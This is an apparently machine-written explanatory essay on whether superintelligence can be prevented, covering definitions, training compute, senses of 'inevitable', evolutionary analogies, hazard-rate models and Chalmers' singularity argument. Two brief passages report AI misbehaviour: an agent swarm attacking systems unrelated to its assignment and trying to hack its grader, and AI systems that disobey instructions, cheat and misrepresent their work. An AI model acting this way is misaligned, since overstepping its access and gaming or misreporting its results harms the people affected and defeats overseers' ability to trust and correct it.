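# Is superintelligence inevitable? Natural law, human choice and deliberate prevention

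## Superintelligence and the dispute over whether it can be prevented

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual tasks. None exists yet. Some of the largest companies in artificial intelligence (AI) expect to build one, and people who make or study AI disagree about whether anybody could stop them or whoever came after them. Some hold that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments, companies or voters decide. Others hold that it depends on decisions about investment, research and law, which people could make differently. Whether superintelligence would be good or bad is a separate question, so a person can consistently think that it would be disastrous and that nobody can prevent it.

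### What the word means

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

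The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is slightly less demanding than Good's. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in "practically every field", with social skills and wisdom counting as well as scientific creativity, so a machine could qualify even if it did not surpass everyone at, for example, telling jokes. Bostrom leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excludes companies and the scientific community. They manage tasks that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Without that exclusion, one could say that superintelligence has existed for centuries, which would leave little to prevent.

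Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It refers to a system about as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual tasks, though usage is loose. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) disclaim any very precise definition and use the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, which would include superintelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, distinguished the two in its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, defining superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

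AGI and superintelligence both require ability across many fields. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they are neither, because they cannot do other tasks such as drafting a letter.

Two other usages cause confusion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids "superintelligence" and writes of "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close enough to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that Amodei's claims about powerful AI bear on superintelligence too. The second usage comes from an executive order President Donald Trump issued in September 2026, which rebranded AI across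 federal agencies as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). In American government documents since then, the phrase can refer to an ordinary chatbot.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

Amodei expects powerful AI to look much like today's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for turning an input into an output by multiplying and adding. During training, a computer uses the network to predict the next word fragment in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions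 of fragments.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Engineers measure it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments).

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion fragments of text (10^13) would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A single specialised chip that manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand working together would need about seventeen days. Frontier developers, meaning the companies or state projects able to train the most capable models of their time, now do larger training runs.

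A frontier developer needs a very large number of chips, fast connections between them, and electricity. Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws more than a kilowatt, so a site with a hundred thousand of them needs more than a hundred megawatts, about what a small city uses.

Data and methods are harder to count. In *On Inevitability*, the programmer and essayist Fernando Borretti (2026) gives a rough chronology of the methods. From 2020 to 2023 everyone was scaling up pretraining, the text-guessing just described. In 2022 and 2023 developers added training on examples of instructions followed well and on human ratings of the model's answers. Then came synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the emphasis has been on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such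 as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The data has also changed, from text that people had already written to tasks that somebody has to construct.

Frontier development also depends on staff and money. Borretti says so few people can push the frontier that they circulate among the same handful of employers, from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) to OpenAI to Anthropic and back. Borretti puts the cost of moving the frontier slightly forward at hundreds of billions of dollars. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city, but this is a strict count that leaves out Google. Investors supply such sums in the hope of large returns. The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a total addressable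 market of $30 trillion.

So far, models have improved fairly predictably at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers have added compute and training tasks. Amodei and several colleagues were among the first to document these "scaling laws". Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take 10^25 FLOP in three years, with no better chips and no loss of quality. A developer can use less compute to train an equally good model or, more usually, use the same amount to train a better one.

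People have made most of this progress, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. To improve a training method, a researcher thinks of a change, codes it, runs a small experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI can do one or more of these steps while a person chooses the direction. In the extreme case, AI does all of them, and a model builds its successor without human involvement. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though writers also use the term for the partial automation that already exists. Amodei (2026) uses it in this partial sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

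### How capable AI is in December 2026

In January 2026 Amodei recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. In November 2026 an AI system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Landymore (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the result sent the world of mathematics into disarray.

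Software has changed about as fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI developers. AI therefore does much of the work of building AI, and by September Amodei judged that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

Models also take actions, including some that nobody asked for. The same September essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about a more capable swarm with the same disposition.

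None of the leading developers says that this amounts to superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman still "look ahead to superintelligence". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", but that process is still under way and has not reached the breadth that the definitions require. Estimates of the time remaining are guesses, but they have become short. The experts in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a news report of 19 November, think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

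### Two statements of the dispute

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it that day as a warning to the world. Most of the essay is about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them. Near the end, though, Amodei writes that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. He adds that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people learned to control fire. He does not think the same of its consequences, and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

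Seven months later, Borretti took the opposite view in an essay. It lists things that Borretti accepts as inevitable, such as the sunrise and the movements of the planets, and then ends with the sentence "Human action is not inevitable." On this view, building a superintelligence is a human action, so people can decline to do it. Borretti thinks they must decline, because a world in which humans are economically useless would eventually have no humans.

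Some people make stronger claims of inevitability than Amodei. Fisher and Severini credit the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with the first published claim, in 1983, that a technological "singularity", a transformation of human life by runaway technical progress, was inevitable. They also discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls it humanity's destiny and expects it in the mid-2040s. Bostrom, in their account, is more cautious and thinks such a future is likely but that nobody can guarantee it in advance. Karpf's view is close to Borretti's. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", he writes, since regulation changes what the market rewards.

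Altman and Brockman are somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's November post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. It also says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which implies that not building it is at least an option.

Amodei has also at least softened what he wrote in January about slowing AI. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. Karpf reports that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to this proposal. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Landymore adds that the company will wait fourteen days before using any new frontier model to improve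 later ones. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

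## What "inevitable" and "contingent" can mean

Amodei calls powerful AI "probably inevitable", and Borretti answers that human action never is. It is not obvious that they contradict each other, because people use "inevitable" for at least five different claims about superintelligence:

1. The laws of nature permit it.
2. The laws of nature, together with the state of the world at some earlier time, require it.
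3. It is a robust outcome, meaning that many different histories would arrive at it.
4. It will come by a given date.
5. No choice makes any difference to whether it comes. This is fatalism.

Some of these claims imply others. If the laws of nature require superintelligence, or if it will come by 2040, then the laws must permit it, because whatever happens must be possible. Robustness also implies that the laws permit superintelligence, since no history can lead to something impossible. But the laws could permit superintelligence without any of the other claims being true, just as physics permits a gold-plated Eiffel Tower that no one expects to be built.

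An outcome can be required without being robust. The entry on chaos in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes systems that are deterministic but sensitive to tiny changes in their starting conditions. If the atmosphere is such a system, its exact state today may require a storm over Lisbon one afternoon in 2030, while a slightly different state would have led to sunshine. An outcome can also be robust without being required. Someone who throws a die a hundred times will almost certainly get a six, though no throw has to be a six. The chance of getting none is about one in eighty million.

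Requirement does not imply fatalism, although people often confuse the two. Even if the laws of nature and the past fix everything, including what people decide, those decisions are still among the causes of what happens next, and a different decision would have had a different result. Ancient philosophers discussed the contrary view as the "idle argument", according to which, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoics replied that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

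Taken literally, fatalism does not imply that superintelligence will come, because people's choices would also make no difference if the laws of nature ruled it out. A fatalist who expects superintelligence is therefore making two claims, that it is coming and that nobody can affect this. A forecast with a date may depend entirely on what people will choose. For example, most bakeries in Paris will open tomorrow morning, although every baker could choose not to open. Dated inevitability adds the claim that the event will happen by the given date whatever people choose.

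### Five test cases

| | Do the laws permit it? | Do the laws and the past require it? | Would most histories reach it? | Is there a firm date? | Is it beyond anyone's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's sunrise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution of eyes | Yes | Unknown | Probably | No | Yes, since nobody was there to choose |
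| Extinction of humanity | Yes | Yes, eventually | Yes | No | Whether, yes; when, no |
| Eradication of smallpox | Yes | Only if they require everything | Doubtful | No, only a target | No |

The sunrise passes every test. Any spinning planet that orbits a star has sunrises. The eclipse is just as certain, and astronomers can time it to the second, but it is not robust. A total eclipse needs a moon that looks at least as large as the sun, and Earth's Moon probably formed from the debris of a collision between the young Earth and another body. A slightly different collision could have left a smaller moon, or none. So an event can depend on an accident long ago and still be impossible for anyone to prevent now.

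Eyes are the standard example of a robust outcome. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that at least 49 animal lineages evolved organs that detect light, and that each of six basic designs, from simple eyespots to the camera eye that humans have, arose at least five times. The count somewhat overstates the case, because the lineages share some genetic inheritance and so are not fully independent trials. *The new biology* recounts that a 1977 survey concluded light receptors had evolved 40 to 65 times essentially from nothing. But in the 1990s biologists found that mutations in versions of the same gene cause similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans.

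Borretti grants that human extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. It still matters whether people start a nuclear war. If Borretti is right, human choices cannot prevent extinction, but they might change when it happens by millions of years.

The eradication of smallpox depended on a decision. It was possible because the virus infects only humans and a good vaccine existed, but the disease had survived well over a century of vaccination when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967. The campaign was meant to take ten years and took less than a year longer, with the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977. Polio is a reason to doubt that somebody would have eradicated smallpox sooner or later just because it was possible. A global campaign against polio began in 1988, also with good vaccines, and the virus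 was still paralysing children in 2025.

### Replaying the tape

Historians and biologists have argued mostly about robustness. Their favourite image comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it to see whether the result would resemble today's living world. Gould doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens*. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, disagreed because he thought Earth offers only a limited number of ways to survive. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) quotes him as saying that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." According to an account of the dispute in *Nautilus*, he thinks that if apes had not evolved big brains, dolphins or crows might have done so and filled the place that humans now occupy.

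Gould lamented that nobody could run the experiment, but biologists have since run small versions of it with microbes. In one that Orgogozo describes, 115 populations of a single strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which had adapted to 37°C, lived at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. Every population came to survive and reproduce better in the heat. Between them they acquired more than a thousand mutations that helped them do so, most of which seemed to affect two main molecular pathways. A longer experiment had a less predictable result. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, report that only one of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate with oxygen present, even after 65,000 generations. When researchers replayed parts of that population's history, they found that the ability depended on particular earlier mutations.

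Across many such experiments, Blount and colleagues find that populations fairly reliably evolve similar overall fitness, but differ more in particular traits and more still in their genes. So whether an outcome is robust depends on how finely one describes it. Gould was asking about something like Homo sapiens and Conway Morris about any animal with a big brain, so on this point both could be right. "Superintelligence" is a coarse description. It specifies what a system can do but not how, so a history without OpenAI, language models or even silicon chips would count as reaching it if it ended with such a system.

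That favours robustness, but biology gives the argument only limited support. Eyes evolved dozens of times, but human-level intelligence evolved only once, and superintelligence has not appeared. Orgogozo lists the probability of complex events that happened only once among the unsolved problems in predicting a replay of evolution.

*Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) offers a definition that fits the image of the tape. An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Necessity in this sense is a matter of degree and is relative to a starting point. Amodei offers two starting points, the transistor and the control of fire, which lead to very different claims. If superintelligence was on its way from 1947, it would still arrive under most variations in the past eighty years. The claim that it was on its way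 from the control of fire also has to cover histories in which nobody ever industrialised.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, allows that in a "re-run" of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or place, or a slow trickle of invention might have replaced it. He still expects most of the important capabilities to arrive in the long run if development continues across many areas. A single event can also change the odds for everything after it. Blount and colleagues point out that such an event may rule out one outcome or make another inevitable from then on.

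### Whether science had to find what it found

Philosophers have a similar dispute about scientific discoveries. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain the same correct results, and deliberately left the question open. In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Martin (2013) sets out the two extremes: Andrew Pickering argued that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks, while Sheldon Glashow holds that even intelligent aliens would arrive at laws equivalent to ours.

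The speed of light illustrates the difficulty with Glashow's side. Kinzel, in *State of the field*, retells Hacking's counterexample to the idea that any serious attempt to measure it would have found the modern figure of about 186,000 miles per second. In the seventeenth century, Ole Römer made a serious attempt and got about 140,000. A believer in inevitability can reply that Römer lacked good instruments, and that anyone with modern equipment who made no mistakes would get the modern figure. This is surely true, but with those conditions added it is close to a tautology.

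Claims that superintelligence is inevitable can also come with conditions. "It is inevitable provided that companies keep investing, governments allow it and researchers keep working" is much easier to defend than "it is inevitable", but people disagree about those very conditions.

Hacking's position, as Martin reconstructs it, is that the questions scientists ask are contingent and the answers much less so. Nothing guaranteed that anybody would ask how fast light travels, but once somebody did, the answer depended on nature. Martin's example from particle physics illustrates a related point, that the date of a discovery can depend on budgets even though the particle was there all along. If the US Congress had been more supportive of basic research, the country might have built its planned Superconducting Super Collider, and physicists might have found the Higgs boson earlier, and in America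 instead of Europe.

A machine, unlike a particle, does not exist until someone makes it. Even a firm yes to Hacking's question would therefore leave open whether anyone will try to build a superintelligence, though it might show that everyone who succeeds will have found much the same principles.

### Accident and choice

"Contingent" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an outcome is sensitive to small accidents or that it depends on deliberate choice. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* lists chance and unpredictability separately from free will and agency among the things scholars have meant by the word. Martin relies on a related distinction from the philosopher John Beatty. Something is "contingent per se" if the same starting point can lead to different ends, and "contingent upon" earlier factors if changing those factors could change the end. Such factors include both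 deliberate choices and events like an asteroid impact.

The asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs was an accident that nobody chose, and Orgogozo remarks that humans would not exist without it. Other outcomes depend on a choice and hardly at all on accidents. Bostrom argues that the distant future can be easier to foresee than the near future, and gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict after one hour but who will predictably be at her destination after five. But she arrives because she means to. If she misses a train she takes the next one, but if she changes her mind, she won't arrive. The smallpox campaign was similar. When refugees returning after a war brought the disease back to Bangladesh in 1972, the vaccinators went after it again.

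AI development has continued through chip shortages, disappointing models and quarrels among founders because thousands of people are trying to make it succeed and repair what goes wrong. The fact that it survived these accidents is therefore hardly evidence about whether it would survive a deliberate decision to stop it.

Whether a decision can change the outcome also depends on who makes it. A single researcher who resigns may change nothing, while a joint decision by the American and Chinese governments could change a great deal. People may therefore be able to change an outcome together even if none of them could change it alone. This doesn't require a theory of free will. Defining contingency by sensitivity lets us set free will aside and still say that human action makes a difference, which Ben-Menahem counts as a merit of the definition.

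### "Eventually" and "by when"

Borretti objects that "inevitable", without a date, covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that much time. Borretti suggests "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Someone might then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Borretti thinks both claims are false, because so few companies are in a position to build either and it costs them so much. Anything 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable, but the claim that something will happen eventually doesn't imply any value of n.

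Leaving out the date makes it easy to argue, fallaciously, that people might as well build superintelligence now because it will come eventually. Borretti compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" The argument needs another premise, such as that superintelligence is better early than late, or that somebody worse will build it soon if the present developers do not. Such premises may be true, but they concern consequences and dates, and eventual inevitability does not support them.

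Fisher and Severini include the time frame among the assumptions behind any view of AI's future, stated or not. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they place among the sceptics, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when estimating AI's effects. Kurzweil's predictions extend to the 2040s and beyond, eventually covering the rest of the universe. The two men's claims could therefore be largely compatible.

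A person can also believe that an outcome is inevitable but be unsure when it will happen. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation of human work is inevitable and that bans can only delay it. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, gives Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, which means he sees even odds that it comes later.

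Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was talking to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence next year. They differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes AI research so much more efficient that a fixed stock of chips yields about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Someone can consistently think that full automation is certain eventually and has about an even chance of happening by 2040. But for a government deciding what to do in the 2030s, an estimate of the date is much more useful than knowing that full automation will happen eventually.

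### An illustration with hazard rates

A small model shows how "eventually" is related to "by when". Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose that for superintelligence this is 5% every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.95, and the chance of getting through T years is 0.95 multiplied by itself T times, so

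chance within T years = 1 − 0.95^T.

A constant 5% chance each year adds up to a 40% chance within ten years and over 99% within a hundred. The cumulative chance passes one half after about thirteen and a half years, which from late 2026 would be mid-2040. That matches Erdil's median, though there is no sign that Erdil reasons this way.

Now suppose that the rate starts at 5% and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. Added up over the whole future, it comes to 0.05 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.72. The chance that the event never happens is e^(−0.72), or about 49%, so the chance that it ever happens is about 51% (53% if counted in yearly steps). If superintelligence has not arrived after a century, the chance that it ever will is less than one in a thousand.

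If an event's annual rate falls towards zero slowly enough, the event will still happen eventually with probability 1. This is true, for example, if the rate is 5% in the first year, a half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third, and so on.

| Hazard rate | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 40% | over 99% | 100% |
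| Starts at 5%, halves every ten years | 30% | 51% | 51% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 14% | 23% | 100% |

The last column depends on whether the hazard rate, added up over all future years, grows without limit or levels off. The event is eventually inevitable only if the rate does not fall towards zero too quickly. In the bottom row it does not, so the event is certain to happen eventually, but its probability takes more than half a million years to reach one half. Someone could accept that the event is inevitable in this sense and see no reason to plan for it.

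Even a low rate makes superintelligence certain eventually if the rate never falls. At a constant 1% a year, the chance is 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries. A high rate today tells us little about whether superintelligence will ever come, because the rate may later fall. People can affect it, for instance by limiting chips, money or research. If such limits held the rate at zero for thirty years and it then went back to 5% for good, superintelligence would come about thirty years later than otherwise, but the chance that it ever came would still be 100%. To lower that chance, people would have to keep the rate low after the thirty years, and keep it falling.

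## The argument that superintelligence will come unless something stops it

Limits on chips, money or research matter only if superintelligence would come without those limits. The philosopher David Chalmers has given the fullest argument that it would. In *The Singularity* (2010), he divides the path to superintelligence into three steps and defends each one, but makes the same exception for all three.

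Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers treats AI++ as superintelligence, though Bostrom's definition is less demanding, since a machine could be much smarter than the best human brains without the gap being that wide. The argument then runs:

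1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence, which he calls AI++, will exist before too long unless something prevents it. To be cautious, he allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step towards superintelligence. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

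A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research could be one. A law of physics that ruled out AI++ would not be a defeater, because then nobody would have the capacity to create it. If "defeater" meant anything that prevents AI++, the argument would conclude only that AI++ will come unless something prevents it, which is trivially true.

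### Human-level AI

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts behave and interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The emulation would count as AI because behaving like an intelligent human is enough to qualify.

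Several well-known objections to machine intelligence do not undermine this argument. John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulated brain might have no mind, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a mindless system that acted superintelligently would change the world just as much as one with a mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that the brain does not work like an ordinary computer, but both allowed that it might still be some other kind of mechanism, which people could try to build. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

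The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it evolved, so we can infer little about how hard intelligence is to produce from the fact that it evolved here. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this and other worries.

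That left emulation as the main support. Chalmers guessed that people could simulate individual brain cells very well by 2100, and allowed another century for whatever else matters inside the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings. Nobody has emulated a human brain so far. The most capable AI systems instead come from machine learning, which Chalmers listed among the other possibilities. These systems already outperform the average person at many intellectual tasks, so the estimate of "within centuries" now looks very cautious.

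Current AI systems still have weaknesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

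### Whether physics or mathematics forbids it

The argument depends on superintelligence being possible. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, says that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It cannot, for example, tell for every possible program whether that program will ever stop running.) But if Fox is right, the same limits apply to people, who are physical systems too, and they leave a great deal of room for greater intelligence. Chalmers pointed out in 2012 that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to a single computational class, so a machine would not have to leave that class to surpass Einstein.

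In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible. They are materialists and accept that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody supplied the equations and the starting state, but they say nobody could, because a brain has about 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. In their view, learning from data would not solve this problem because human life is "non-ergodic", which means that averages over many cases can mislead about how a single case unfolds over time.

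They illustrate this with a gamble. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round and eventually has almost nothing left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model trained on past human behaviour is likewise not guaranteed to work in the future, because it will meet situations that differ from its training data.

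This shows that there is no guarantee, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility. People manage to learn from the past in the same unpredictable world, also without a guarantee. An AI also does not need a model of every particle in a person's brain. Chalmers' emulation has to match behaviour only approximately, and machine learning does not start from a model of the brain.

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so quickly with its size that no feasible computer could solve large cases.

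In the proof, an engineer wants to create AI by learning from data. Each data point pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer's method must use this data to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The proof relies on a puzzle already known to be intractable. The solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. A method that could learn human behaviour could supposedly solve the puzzle too, since one could run it on the examples and see whether it found a program that beat chance. As the puzzle is intractable, learning human behaviour must be too.

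Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including one produced by encryption, while human behaviour is much more structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle. Guerzhoy also shows that the proof doesn't depend on the data being about people, so it would equally imply that computers cannot learn to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have done successfully since 2012.

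Finding some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn might repair the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be easy, and says that nobody has proved AGI to be either impossible or inevitable.

The AI results of 2026 make both impossibility claims harder to believe. Landgrebe and Smith object that test scores are unreliable, partly because the questions and answers leak into the training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is a fair complaint about exams, but leakage cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, because there was no known proof to leak. Van Rooij and colleagues, who call present systems "decoys", could reply that a machine can prove theorems without thinking as people do, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not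 require human-like thinking.

Others can check a proof, and a machine can practise on problems with checkable answers. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case about open-ended activities, such as long conversations in which people's intentions keep shifting. The mathematical results are weaker evidence of what machines can do in such activities.

### Going beyond the human level

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible,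 because people could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Frontier developers have since done more or less this, with more compute and better methods.

An opponent can still say that human intelligence is at or near the maximum. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, asks in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. Machines have also passed the best humans at chess, which is direct evidence that the human level is not the maximum in at least one field.

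Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody would call squirrels more intelligent than humans. Kelly also thinks abilities trade off against each other, so a mind that does everything will do nothing best. Machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, takes a similar view in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, calling intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue.

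Superintelligence can be defined even if intelligence has no single scale. If one system does better than another at nearly every task, it is ahead on any reasonable way of combining the scores. Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming might be the first and scientific reasoning the second. It is uncertain whether the two rise together, and Chalmers admits that the link is more plausible for doing science than for, say, being happy.

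Kelly's point about trade-offs is a prediction that no single system will do everything better than people, and it is too early to say that it has failed. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. But the trade-off is weaker for software than for animals or vehicles, because a general model that is poor at chess can run a chess program.

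### Good's explosion and the proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, so the first is "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers turns this into a proof by mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some amount. If every machine can produce a successor that exceeds it by at least that amount, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

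This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests the thesis might fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve like this never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21% (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

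| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | about 13,800 times | no limit |
| 10% divided by the number of the generation | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | no limit, but more than 600 generations to double |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | never above 1.22 times |

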